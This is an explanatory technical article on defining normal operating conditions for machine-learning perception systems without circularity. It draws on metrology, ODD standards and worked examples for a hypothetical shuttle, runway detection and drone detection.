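# Defining normal operating conditions for testing learned perception systems without assuming they are correct

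## What normal operating conditions are and how their definition can become circular

A learned perception system combines sensors, such as cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), with a machine-learning model that turns their data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". Engineers train the model on many examples, usually images on which people have marked the objects. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the marks. Carmakers use such systems to find pedestrians and traffic signs, and aerospace engineers are studying them for tasks such as locating a runway from an approaching aircraft.

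The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception built with machine learning "will never be perfect", and that designers have to plan around its errors. A claim that such a system is reliable is therefore a claim about how often it errs. To measure that, testers need to score the model's output against a reference truth, a record of what was really there. One common score is the miss rate, the share of real objects that the model fails to report.

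Any such rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the simple example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy on average, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Neither tester has made a mistake, and the results for the same classifier differ only because the proportions do. The same arithmetic applies to a pedestrian detector tested on a mix of sunny afternoons and rainy nights.

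So makers have to say which conditions their reliability figure covers. The stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to function is usually called its operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. The standard definition in that field, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), covers the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including environment, geography, time of day and features of the traffic or road. European aviation regulators use nearly the same words, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes. Normal, or nominal, conditions are the part of the ODD in which the maker claims the stated reliability without extra precautions such as a lower speed.

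A hypothetical shuttle travels at 10 m/s and detects pedestrians with a camera. Its makers sort the conditions on its route into three levels of light, two of visibility, two of rain and two of lens cleanliness, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A passenger learns very little from the claim that "the shuttle rarely misses a pedestrian in normal conditions" until someone says which of the 24 combinations count as normal, and why.

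### Why a specification is hard to write

Safety engineers normally work from a specification, which states what a component must do for every input it may receive. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People recognise pedestrians without effort, but human categories seem to be only partly definable by rules and to need examples as well, which is why engineers use learning for this task. The word "pedestrian" is also a problem because, read literally, it might exclude a man sitting on the kerb. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests writing "person" instead, to capture what the specification's writers meant.

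In practice, the training examples take the place of the missing specification. The National Academies describe them as the specification of a learned component, though one that will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because it is finite, nobody can guarantee that it represents future inputs, and the dangerous cases are often rare. They also assessed how many of the methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, still apply without a specification. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can understand the model's inner workings. For testing, having a specification matters far more than understanding the model, since 97% of the testing methods still apply when there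 is a specification but engineers cannot interpret the model.

Developers often discover their requirements along the way. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. One described starting from a rough set of requirements and then testing on real roads to "discover and learn exactly how we want to behave". That is a sensible way to develop a product, but a test that produced a requirement cannot afterwards serve as an independent check on it. The case study *Setting AI in context* (2022), based on interviews about an automotive supplier's work, found ambiguity in how teams arrive at an ODD and missing documentation of their assumptions. As a result, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a limit came from the job the vehicle has to do or from earlier test results.

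The difficulty of defining a pedestrian does not excuse a vague definition of normal conditions. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person, but engineers can write down how much light there was and how fast the vehicle was going. Dario and colleagues note that, at the level of the whole system, conditions can be stated as limits on position, speed or weather. Such a description can be independent of the model, even though it will never be complete. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an operational design domain (ODD) can only ever be a coarse description, because a single road junction has practically endless variations once illumination, weather, colours and textures are included.

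### The circle

The circular argument runs as follows.

1. The model is reliable in normal conditions.
2. Normal conditions are those in which the model performs well.
3. Therefore the model is reliable in the conditions in which it performs well.

The conclusion is true of every model. If a tester finds a scene in which the detector fails, the scene counts as abnormal under the second premise and the first premise still holds, so no test can refute the claim. For example, a detector that always reports an empty road is right about every image without a pedestrian. If we define its normal conditions as those in which it is right, they include only empty streets, where it makes no errors.

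Dario and colleagues distinguish three sets of inputs: those that comply with the ODD, those that come from the same statistical distribution as the training data, and the "model scope", which contains every input on which a particular model is correct. A definition of normal operating conditions becomes circular when it uses the model scope in place of the ODD. An engineer can check whether an input complies with the ODD without running the model. The model scope differs for each model and is purely theoretical, because determining it would require knowing both the truth and the model's answer for every possible input.

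The training distribution is a poor substitute for either. Models sometimes succeed on inputs unlike anything in their training data and fail on inputs that closely resemble it. A maker who defines normal as "similar to the training data" at least makes a claim that can turn out false, but the definition then depends on whatever data the team happened to collect.

A small change of wording can make the definition circular. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) introduces the ODD as the region in which a vehicle system "can" safely operate, but formally defines it as the region within which engineers designed the system to operate safely. Only the formal definition avoids circularity, because a system can fail to do what it was designed to do. If the ODD were defined as where the system "can" operate safely, every failure would move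 the boundary to exclude the conditions in which it occurred. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) avoids the problem by defining the ODD in the first phase of its process, using scenarios from mission experts that cover the weather, the drones and birds that might appear, and features such as the position of the sun.

### Four ways into the circle

Few engineers would write the second premise down. It tends to arrive through ordinary decisions, each of which can look harmless.

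The most obvious way to make the definition circular is to draw the limits around the model's successes. Suppose a shuttle spends an autumn on its route and misses people mainly at dusk in the rain. Its makers exclude wet evenings from the normal conditions and publish the miss rate from the remaining drives. They chose that limit because the miss rate within it was low, so the same drives cannot also be evidence that the rate is low. Keeping the shuttle in its depot on wet evenings may well be wise, but any passengers who need to get home at those times will still need transport. Makers can legitimately use a model's errors to set limits, provided they then test those limits on fresh data.

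Makers can also let the model's own output decide which conditions are normal. Many models attach a confidence score to their answers, and Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mention it as one signal that a system might watch during operation. Using it to define normal conditions is another matter. Imagine 1,000 illustrative test images, 100 of which the shuttle's model gets wrong. The team ranks the images by confidence and discards the lowest 200 as abnormal, and 80 of the errors go with them:

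- before: 100 / 1,000 = 10% errors
- after: (100 − 80) / (1,000 − 200) = 20 / 800 = 2.5% errors

The reported error rate has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, although the model has not changed. The model is wrong on 40% of the discarded images, and if the test resembles the route, one in five images on the route will be of that kind. A fair report would state that the model rejects 20% of all images and errs on 2.5% of those it accepts, and would explain what the shuttle does after a rejection. If the shuttle brakes, the rejections may prevent accidents, but 120 of them will be false alarms on images that the model got right.

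The example also assumes that confidence scores are more reliable than they usually are. According to Abrecht and colleagues, deep networks typically give poorly calibrated confidence, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are not right 90% of the time, and the calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. The score would have to work in just those unusual conditions. A detector that misses a pedestrian completely may also produce no detection that could receive a low score, so its output would look like a confident report of an empty road.

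Circularity can enter through the reference truth instead. Labelling images by hand is slow, so a team might use a larger detector, trained on similar data, to label the shuttle's test footage. Suppose the footage contains 100 pedestrians. The larger detector finds 90, and the shuttle's model finds 85 of those 90 and nobody else. Scored against the labels, the shuttle misses 5 of 90, or about 5.6%, but it has actually missed 15 of 100. The test doesn't count the ten people both models overlooked, and adding more footage labelled in the same way would not correct this. Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor-quality labels, including those made by algorithms, can make an evaluation unreliable, and that the error can go in either direction.

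The definition can also become circular after scoring, when someone reviews the shuttle's misses and deletes images with glare, a half-hidden pedestrian or a smeared lens as unrepresentative. Each deletion may sound reasonable, but because nobody searches the successes for the same problems, the test set loses difficult images only where the model failed. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a better response, in which a team finds that the model fails more often on images with bright sunlight and collects more of them. They also insist on hiding from the developers the verification data used for the final independent check.

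### A question for someone who has not seen the output

One way to test a definition of normal conditions is to have someone who has never seen the model's output decide which scenes count as normal, using only the written definition, the instrument readings, a map and a clock. The definition is independent of the model if they can do this, and circular if they need to know how the detector performed.

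In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, only part of the definition of normal operating conditions could be checked against the data. Their ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, within 4° of the centreline on either side, and within set ranges of descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Anyone with the position and attitude records can apply these limits. The researchers did so and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 training images, about 64%, complied. They removed the rest before training their detector, so the exclusions did not depend on its results. The ODD also requires clear daylight and no adverse weather, but the researchers could not check these conditions because the dataset had no record of weather or lighting.

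The AMLAS guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, also includes an example about lighting, in which the developers of an object classifier assume that it will work only in "good lighting conditions". The guidance says this assumption may be based on the capabilities of the sensors, historic use, and the data used for training and verification. Hawkins and colleagues are right that engineers must recognise and record such assumptions, but "good lighting conditions" does not work as a definition of normal conditions. Two people looking at the same street at dusk could disagree about whether the light is good, and after an accident they might be tempted to settle the argument by asking whether the classifier had worked, which would make the definition circular.

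Some bases for the assumption are better than others. Developers can derive a light level from the camera's capabilities, independently of the classifier. Historic use is independent of the classifier only if operators were not already avoiding the hours when an earlier version failed. The training data reflect where the developers collected images, which may not be where the vehicle has to drive.

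The next example in the guidance comes much closer to a non-circular definition. A self-driving car may use its pedestrian detector only in daylight. The system measures the light, and the car hands control back to a human driver when the light falls below a level written in the description of the operating environment. A light meter can therefore determine whether conditions are normal, and using measurable quantities like this is the way to avoid circularity. The guidance gives no figure for the level, so a real project would still have to choose one and justify it.

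Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient. The makers of the illustrative shuttle could define normal as noon on a dry day with an empty car park. Anyone could apply that definition, but it would be useless. They could also set the light limit at the level where the misses begin. A stranger with a meter could apply that limit too, and new data could then refute the claim, which is a real gain. But the limit would describe what the model can do without establishing what it must handle on the route. It therefore also matters who chose each limit and when, who recorded the truth, and whether anyone removed test cases after seeing the scores.

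### Sorting the data without looking at the answers

A definition of normal also needs names for data that fall near its limits, outside them, or inside them by mistake. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) provides such names for aviation. Its example describes an aircraft's take-off by altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The model's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from sea level to 15,000 ft.

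| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD and correct with respect to the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case, feasible | At a corner of the ODD, where limits meet | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
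| Corner case, infeasible | A meeting of limits that cannot reasonably occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of an error in handling the data | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but would be outside if the list of parameters were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature left out |

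In the definition of nominal, the word "correct" describes the data. The definition would be circular if "correct" meant that the model answers correctly. Kaakai and colleagues list model underperformance as a possible effect of nominal data, both on particular known inputs and in whole regions that training did not cover. A nominal input can therefore receive a wrong answer and remain nominal, and the error counts against the model.

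The categories depend on which part of the system is being considered, so engineers can narrow a model's task honestly. In the example, the aircraft must also take off from airports as low as 1,300 ft below sea level, but there is too little data from such places to train the model, so the engineers restrict it to sea level and above. A take-off at −1,300 ft and Mach 0.4 is then an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the larger component around it, which must still handle it by other means. The shuttle makers, by contrast, excluded wet evenings without making anyone responsible for handling them.

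Limits can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the design is meant to serve them, those outliers should have been classed as nominal, and the upper limit should rise to about Mach 0.5. How the aircraft fly justifies this change, regardless of which model is on board.

Inliers and novelties are harder to deal with because they look normal to anyone who applies the written definition. A novelty may also go undetected in operation, since a system that could recognise it would already be measuring the missing parameter. For the illustrative shuttle, a low sun shining straight into the camera could be a novelty. Light, visibility, rain and lens can all be in their normal bands while glare hides a pedestrian. Kaakai and colleagues expect such discoveries during testing and in service, and expect engineers to redefine the ODD in response. This is legitimate,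 but it can make the definition circular, because almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on a parameter that nobody listed. The shuttle's makers can guard against that by measuring the sun's angle for every scene in the test, including those in which the detector found everyone, and applying the new limit to all of them.

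## Writing the conditions as quantities measured without the model

Engineers can describe the normal operating conditions of a learned perception system the way makers of weighing scales and thermometers do for their instruments. To tell customers when to trust a reading, these makers list the outside quantities that can disturb it and publish a permitted range for each. A customer can use other instruments to check whether conditions are within those ranges, without knowing whether the reading was right.

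### The precedent in metrology

*2.52 influence quantity*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines the term as a quantity that does not affect what is being measured but affects the relation between the instrument's reading and the measurement result. For example, when a micrometer is used to measure the length of a metal rod, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because a warm micrometer gives a different reading for the same rod. The rod's own temperature is not an influence quantity, because warming the rod changes the length being measured.

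Light affects a pedestrian detector much as temperature affects the micrometer. Nightfall changes how well the model's output matches the people on the road, but it does not change who is there. Condition variables are measurable quantities, such as light level, that can change the model's error without changing what there is to perceive.

Rain puts drops on the lens and also sends people indoors or under umbrellas, so comparing a wet street with a dry one measures both effects at once. JCGM's *4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* describes a cleaner comparison, in which the measured value stays the same while the influence quantity changes. For the hypothetical shuttle, a tester could put the same mannequin in the same spot at 2,000 lux and again at 20 lux.

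The permitted ranges are called rated operating conditions. JCGM defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold during measurement for the instrument to "perform as designed", and notes that such conditions generally specify intervals of values. These intervals keep the definition from being circular, even though it mentions performance. If a kitchen scale has a rated range of 10 to 40 °C and reads 50 g too high at 20 °C, the scale is faulty, and its maker cannot reply that 20 °C must have been abnormal. *Rated operating conditions* (2022), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), has clearer wording for weighing instruments, whose characteristics are "intended to lie" within the maximum permissible errors when conditions are in the stated range. An instrument may not perform as intended, so a test can refute the claim that it stays within those errors.

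The vocabulary also separates the conditions in which an instrument should work from those in which people test it. JCGM's *4.11 reference operating condition* is a condition that testers prescribe for evaluating performance or comparing results. According to a note in the same entry, the electrical industry's vocabulary uses "reference condition" for the conditions in which the instrument's uncertainty is smallest. A maker who measured errors only under those conditions, and then quoted them for the whole rated range, would make the instrument look more accurate than it is.

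The comparison is limited because a scale has only a handful of influence quantities, and physics explains how most of them act, while nobody has a complete list for a neural network. Being a pedestrian is also a "nominal property" rather than a quantity like length or mass, and metrologists are only now giving such properties a full treatment. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which was open for voting from April to July 2026, adds a chapter on them and keeps the terms "influence quantity" and "rated operating conditions". The definitions above come from the third edition.

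### The procedure

Applied to a perception system, the metrologists' method has four steps.

1. List the condition variables. People who know the route, the weather and the camera go through light, air, scene and sensor, and write down whatever could change the image or the model's reading of it.
2. Choose a unit and an instrument for each variable, and state where the instrument sits and over what period it averages.
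3. State the permitted range, and how far the instrument's reading may be from the true value.
4. State which combinations are excluded even though each variable is within its own range, and what the vehicle does when it meets one.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the main international standard for road vehicles and requires much of this. It sorts the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Whoever writes the ODD "shall provide the objective measurement" for every attribute. A figure in lux could meet that requirement, but "good lighting" would not.

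ISO also specifies that if makers include a broad attribute, everything beneath it is included as well. A domain that lists "rain" without a figure therefore covers rain of any intensity. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm/h, its makers must state that limit. Everything inside a mapped zone also belongs to the domain unless the makers explicitly exclude it. This helps prevent circularity, because makers cannot claim after an accident that their definition implicitly excluded storms.

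The standard does not cover basic test procedures or monitoring requirements for the attributes, so a team still has to decide how its light meter will work in practice. Its wording is also inconsistent. The introduction uses "can", which is circular, while a later clause uses "designed to operate safely".

### Light and air

Illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, is the obvious measure of light, and a cheap meter can measure it in lux. Direct midday sun gives around 100,000 lux, a lit street perhaps 10, and a full moon a fraction of 1. A limit in lux needs to specify the surface where the light is measured and the direction the meter faces. A sensor lying flat on the shuttle's roof records light from the sky, but the coat of a pedestrian facing the shuttle may receive much less light, or much more if the headlights are on.

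In 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking that defines the lighting for its pedestrian tests by illuminance. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and darkness tests require at most 0.2 lux. These limits don't depend on any carmaker's model, and anyone with a suitable meter can check them. But the daylight limit is 10,000 times the darkness limit, and dusk and most street lighting fall between the two. Passing both sets of tests therefore doesn't show how a car would perform on a street at dusk. Metrologists would call these limits reference conditions rather than a rated range.

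Illuminance also misses glare. The sun's height above the horizon and its angle to the camera's axis follow from the date, the time, the vehicle's position and its heading, so engineers can calculate them without a sensor. If the camera points horizontally, the sun is at height *h*, and its compass direction differs from the camera's by *a*, the angle *θ* between the sun and the camera's axis is given by

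cos *θ* = cos *h* × cos *a*

With the sun 10° up and 15° to one side, *θ* is about 18°, which would put the sun inside the picture of many cameras. FMVSS 127 excludes such cases from its daylight tests by not allowing testers to drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the vehicle's line horizontally. The formula doesn't account for clouds, so a team needs a light reading to tell whether the sun was shining.

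Meteorologists usually measure visibility in fog and haze by meteorological optical range, the distance in metres over which the air weakens a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. A common type of sensor estimates this distance from the light that droplets scatter in a small volume of air. This method works well in even haze but badly in patchy fog, since a sensor at the depot may show clear air while there is fog on the road by the river.

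Measuring rain in millimetres per hour requires a gauge that responds quickly enough. A common type collects water in a small bucket that tips after each 0.2 mm. At 2.5 mm/h it tips once every 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.08 hours, or 4.8 minutes, during which a shuttle moving at 10 m/s covers 2.9 km. ISO gives the example of a domain that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain, and a slow gauge is poorly suited to enforcing such a limit. An optical sensor that counts drops can report every minute. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a British guide to applying the ISO standard, gives detailed examples of how to describe rainfall over space and time. Even a perfect rain reading leaves out spray from lorries and reflections from a road that stays wet after the rain has stopped, so these need separate entries where they matter.

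### The scene and the camera

Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, notes that influence quantities can come from the environment, the measured system or the measuring equipment. For a perception system, the environment is the light and air, the measured system is the scene, and the equipment is the camera.

Engineers can survey the fixed parts of a scene, such as lane widths, junctions and bus shelters, and put them on a map. For a particular pedestrian, the details that matter most are how far away the person is, how much of them is hidden by something like a parked van, and how strongly their clothing contrasts with the background. Testers can measure these details for a mannequin, but the shuttle cannot measure them for a real person it has not yet detected. If its makers defined normal conditions as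 those in which "pedestrians are clearly visible", nobody could tell in advance whether a street qualified, and after a miss the makers could always argue that the person had been hard to see. These details belong instead in the statement of what the model has to detect, which might be anyone within 30 m who is at least half visible, whatever they are wearing.

The camera's own state is different again, because much of it shows up only in the camera's settings or images.

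| Variable | Unit | How to measure it without the model | Measurable outside the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminance | lux | Light meter | Yes |
| Sun's height and angle to the camera axis | degrees | Calculation from time, position and heading | Yes |
| Visibility | metres | Scatter sensor | Yes |
| Rain | mm/h | Gauge or drop-counting sensor | Yes |
| Fixed scenery | metres, counts | Survey and map | Yes |
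| Exposure time and gain | milliseconds, decibels | Camera's log | No |
| Focus | width of a blurred edge, in pixels | Picture of a test chart | No |
| Noise | variation in pixel values | Picture of an evenly lit grey card | No |
| Dirt on the lens cover | % of area covered | Inspection against a lit panel | At the depot, but rarely on the road |
| Calibration | pixels | Known positions of targets compared with their positions in the picture | No |
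| Ageing | hours of service | Service log, with repeated focus and noise tests | Hours yes, effects no |

A definition can use the camera's data without becoming circular, as long as it does not use the model's outputs. The "No" entries meet this condition. For example, a picture of a test chart passes through the camera, but the pedestrian detector plays no part in judging the picture's sharpness.

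Using the camera's data as a substitute for measuring the conditions outside is riskier. The drone-detection project in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* converts conditions in the world into properties of the image, including a permitted range for mean brightness. A camera with automatic exposure can take equally bright pictures at noon and at dusk by collecting light for longer or amplifying the signal at dusk, but the dusk picture will have more motion blur or noise. Brightness alone wouldn't distinguish the two, so a team should also log exposure time and gain, and keep using the light meter.

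Sensor state is also easy to forget. ISO 34503 covers the vehicle's internal aspects in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions", and the annex is informative, so following it is optional. A team that worked through only the main list could describe roads and weather thoroughly without mentioning a dirty lens.

### Ranges and relations

A range limits one variable at a time. A specification made only of ranges often permits more than anyone intended, because it allows every combination of values within those ranges, including those where every variable is at its worst.

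Relations deal with this by making the limit on one variable depend on another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Separate limits on speed and weather would allow 60 km/h in rain, which the relation rules out. ISO requires makers to write such dependencies in a prescribed format so that the vehicle or a dispatcher can compare them with current conditions.

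Some relations are between things in the scene. The drone project treats a green drone in front of grass as an edge case because the drone and the background look similar, although each is ordinary on its own. The team treats distant aeroplanes, which can look like small drones, as outliers, and points out that an operator can make them as rare as necessary by not installing the system near airports. This condition is simpler to apply because the operator can check it on a map, without judging any images.

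Other relations arise because one variable is a poor substitute for another. The drone project's ODD permits hours from 6 am to 10 pm and lighting from sunny to slightly cloudy. In much of Europe, 6 am in December is within the permitted hours but too dark for the permitted lighting. The hours are convenient for planning, but a tester should sort the images by measured light.

### From the aircraft to the image

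Aviation engineers pass the operating conditions down through the design, from the aircraft system to the component that contains the model, and then to the images. They do this because a limit on the weather around an aircraft does not specify which images a data team should collect.

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for the refinement of those conditions for the component that contains the model. (In the car industry, "ODD" usually refers to the whole driving system.) EASA adds the ODD because descriptions of whole systems lack the detail engineers need to select training data and monitor inputs. The paper is guidance and covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them. In its notice NPA 2025-07, EASA has since proposed detailed specifications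 for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

An industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, takes a similar approach and calls the component an "ML constituent". The runway and drone projects both used drafts and published accounts of the standard before its release, so their terms and steps may differ from the final text. The drone team expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025.

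*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines the conditions level by level for a camera system that finds a runway during landing. The top level is a "generic landing approach cone", the set of positions and attitudes an aircraft may have on a realistic approach. Positions are measured relative to the aiming point, a marked spot 300 m beyond the start of the runway.

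| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

All six entries are plain ranges, but the permitted height shrinks with distance because the engineers expressed the vertical limits as an angle. At 3 nautical miles (5,556 m), the aircraft may be between about 213 and 369 m high. At 0.08 nautical miles (148 m), it may be only about 6 to 10 m high. Separate ranges for distance (148 to 5,556 m) and height (6 to 369 m) would have allowed an aircraft to be 369 m up and 148 m from the aiming point, although it could not possibly land from there. The angle excludes such cases without a separate rule, and a good choice of variable can remove the need for many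 exclusions in this way.

The domain gets narrower at the next level down, the component. Cappi and colleagues require the runway to have the usual pattern of stripes near its start, the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway, and the whole runway to be visible in the image. They add the second restriction because an object detector alone could hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. The limitation comes from the technique, so the team sends the restrictions back to the system's designers, who must renegotiate the operating conditions or change the architecture.

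An airport chart is enough to check the stripes and the parallel runways. Visibility of the whole runway is harder to check. The aircraft's position, its attitude and the camera's field of view show whether the runway should fit in the frame, but not whether cloud hides part of it. Using the detector to check for cloud would make the definition circular, so the check needs a weather measurement or, in testing, a person who inspects the image without seeing the detector's output.

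Even with these restrictions, the component's domain is the infinite set of images that a camera might record during a landing, which doesn't help someone choose a dataset. So Cappi and colleagues use the geometry of the landing and the camera's focal length to translate the cone into positions in the image. In a basic camera model, an object's width in pixels is its real width times the focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With an illustrative focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 45 m wide runway would be about 16 pixels across at 3 nautical miles and about 600 at 0.08, and anyone can check a dataset against figures like these.

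Weather is harder to translate into measured quantities. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it through image properties such as contrast and brightness, and insist that each translation be justified. They also note that the distribution may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. But different causes can produce the same value. Mist lowers contrast, for example, and so does a grey runway surrounded by pale ground. A range of contrast could therefore admit images taken in forbidden weather and reject some from permitted weather, so it is worth keeping the original weather record alongside the image measurements.

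### The shuttle's conditions

The hypothetical shuttle needs only a short specification. The figures below are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one from the route, the camera and the stopping distance.

| Variable | Instrument | Possible error | Bands | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Meter lying flat on the roof, 10-second average | ±5% | Daylight: 1,000 lux or more; dusk: 10 to under 1,000 lux; night: under 10 lux | No limit |
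| Visibility | Scatter sensors at two stops, 1-minute average | ±10% | Clear: 500 m or more; hazy: 100 to under 500 m | Under 100 m |
| Rain | Drop-counting sensors at the same stops, 1-minute average | ±0.5 mm/h | Light: under 2.5 mm/h, including none; heavy: 2.5 to 10 mm/h | Over 10 mm/h |
| Lens cover | Photograph against a lit panel, before and after each trip | ±1 percentage point | Clean: under 5% covered; dirty: 5 to 20% | Over 20% |

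Together, the bands give these 24 combinations:

| | Light rain, clean lens | Light rain, dirty lens | Heavy rain, clean lens | Heavy rain, dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Daylight, hazy | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Dusk, clear | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Dusk, hazy | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Night, clear | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Night, hazy | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

All 24 combinations lie inside the ODD, but not all of them have to be normal. If the operator decided that the shuttle must slow to 5 m/s at night with a dirty lens, this rule would apply to combinations 18, 20, 22 and 24. They would remain in the ODD, but the makers could claim normal operation at full speed only in the other 20.

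The column of possible errors matters near the boundaries between bands. If a sensor reads 2.3 mm/h and may be wrong by 0.5, the true rate could be as high as 2.8. While carrying passengers, the shuttle should therefore behave as if the rain were heavy. In testing, the same rule could make the miss rate for heavy rain look better than it is, because moving every borderline scene into the heavy-rain band adds scenes in which the rain was probably light. Testers would do better to test well inside each band and report the borderline scenes separately.

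### When a variable is missing

The shuttle's table has no entry for the position of the sun. Suppose that in combination 1, the easiest of the 24, the model misses 1% of pedestrians when the sun is high or behind the camera and 20% when a low sun shines into the lens. The testers work around midday and measure 1%. In winter service, 30% of encounters with pedestrians happen while the shuttle is driving into a low sun, and the miss rate becomes

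0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

Every instrument would still show combination 1. The testers measured correctly, but they applied their midday figure to the whole combination. The low-sun scenes are novelties as Kaakai and colleagues define the term.

Adding two bands for the sun, in view or not, increases the table from 24 combinations to 40. The 16 daylight and dusk combinations double, but the 8 night ones do not because the sun cannot be in view at night. Five more variables with two bands each, all independent of the others, would multiply the table by 32. No team can add everything that might matter, and ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute of the place where the vehicle drives. It therefore expects vehicles to have a fallback manoeuvre for leaving the domain. The fallback will not help with a missing variable unless something else reveals the problem.

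A missing variable is much easier to add if the testers kept good records. If they stored the time, position and heading with every image, they can calculate the sun's angle for old drives and divide all the results again, including the successes. Weather is harder to recover later, as in the runway study by Dario and colleagues, and so is dirt on the lens. A team that is unsure which variables matter should therefore give priority to those it cannot reconstruct and record them from the first day of testing, even if they are not yet in the table.

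## Setting the limits from the task, physics and human vision

The hypothetical shuttle's table excludes visibility below 100 m, but nothing so far justifies choosing that figure over 50 m or 200 m. The shuttle's makers can set the limit by working out how far ahead the shuttle has to detect a person, how much of that person the camera can record in fog or poor light, and when people can still recognise what is in front of them. They can do this without running the model, so the limit doesn't depend on where the detector starts to fail.

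### How far ahead the shuttle has to see

A vehicle travels some way before its brakes act and further while it slows down. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The illustrative shuttle travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to start braking after it detects someone, and slows by 4 m/s every second:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m

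Normal conditions must therefore allow the shuttle to detect a pedestrian more than 17.5 m away. The earlier requirement to detect anyone within 30 m leaves 12.5 m to spare, which the shuttle covers in 1.25 s. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 21.7 m and the margin falls to 8.3 m.

Speed matters most because the formula squares it. At 5 m/s the shuttle stops in about 5.6 m, so its makers can allow worse visibility if it slows down. The same formula applies where something other than weather limits the view. If a parked van hides people until they are 10 m away, the shuttle has to pass it at no more than about 7 m/s.

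Regulators already set limits of this kind. Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping (United Nations, 2020), in force since January 2021, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m for a car with a maximum speed of 60 km/h. With a 0.5 s delay, such a car would need to brake at about 3.7 m/s² to stop in that distance, which is close to the shuttle's figure. The manufacturer declares the car's range, and a testing body checks that the car detects a road user at least that far away. If it doesn't, the car fails and the required minimum stays at 46 m.

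*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes a general method for setting perception requirements. Engineers analyse what could go wrong in each driving situation, then derive which facts the vehicle must perceive, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. For example, a large pothole matters for safety, but slight roughness matters only for comfort. These requirements can differ between two streets in the same weather, because more people might run into the road near a school.

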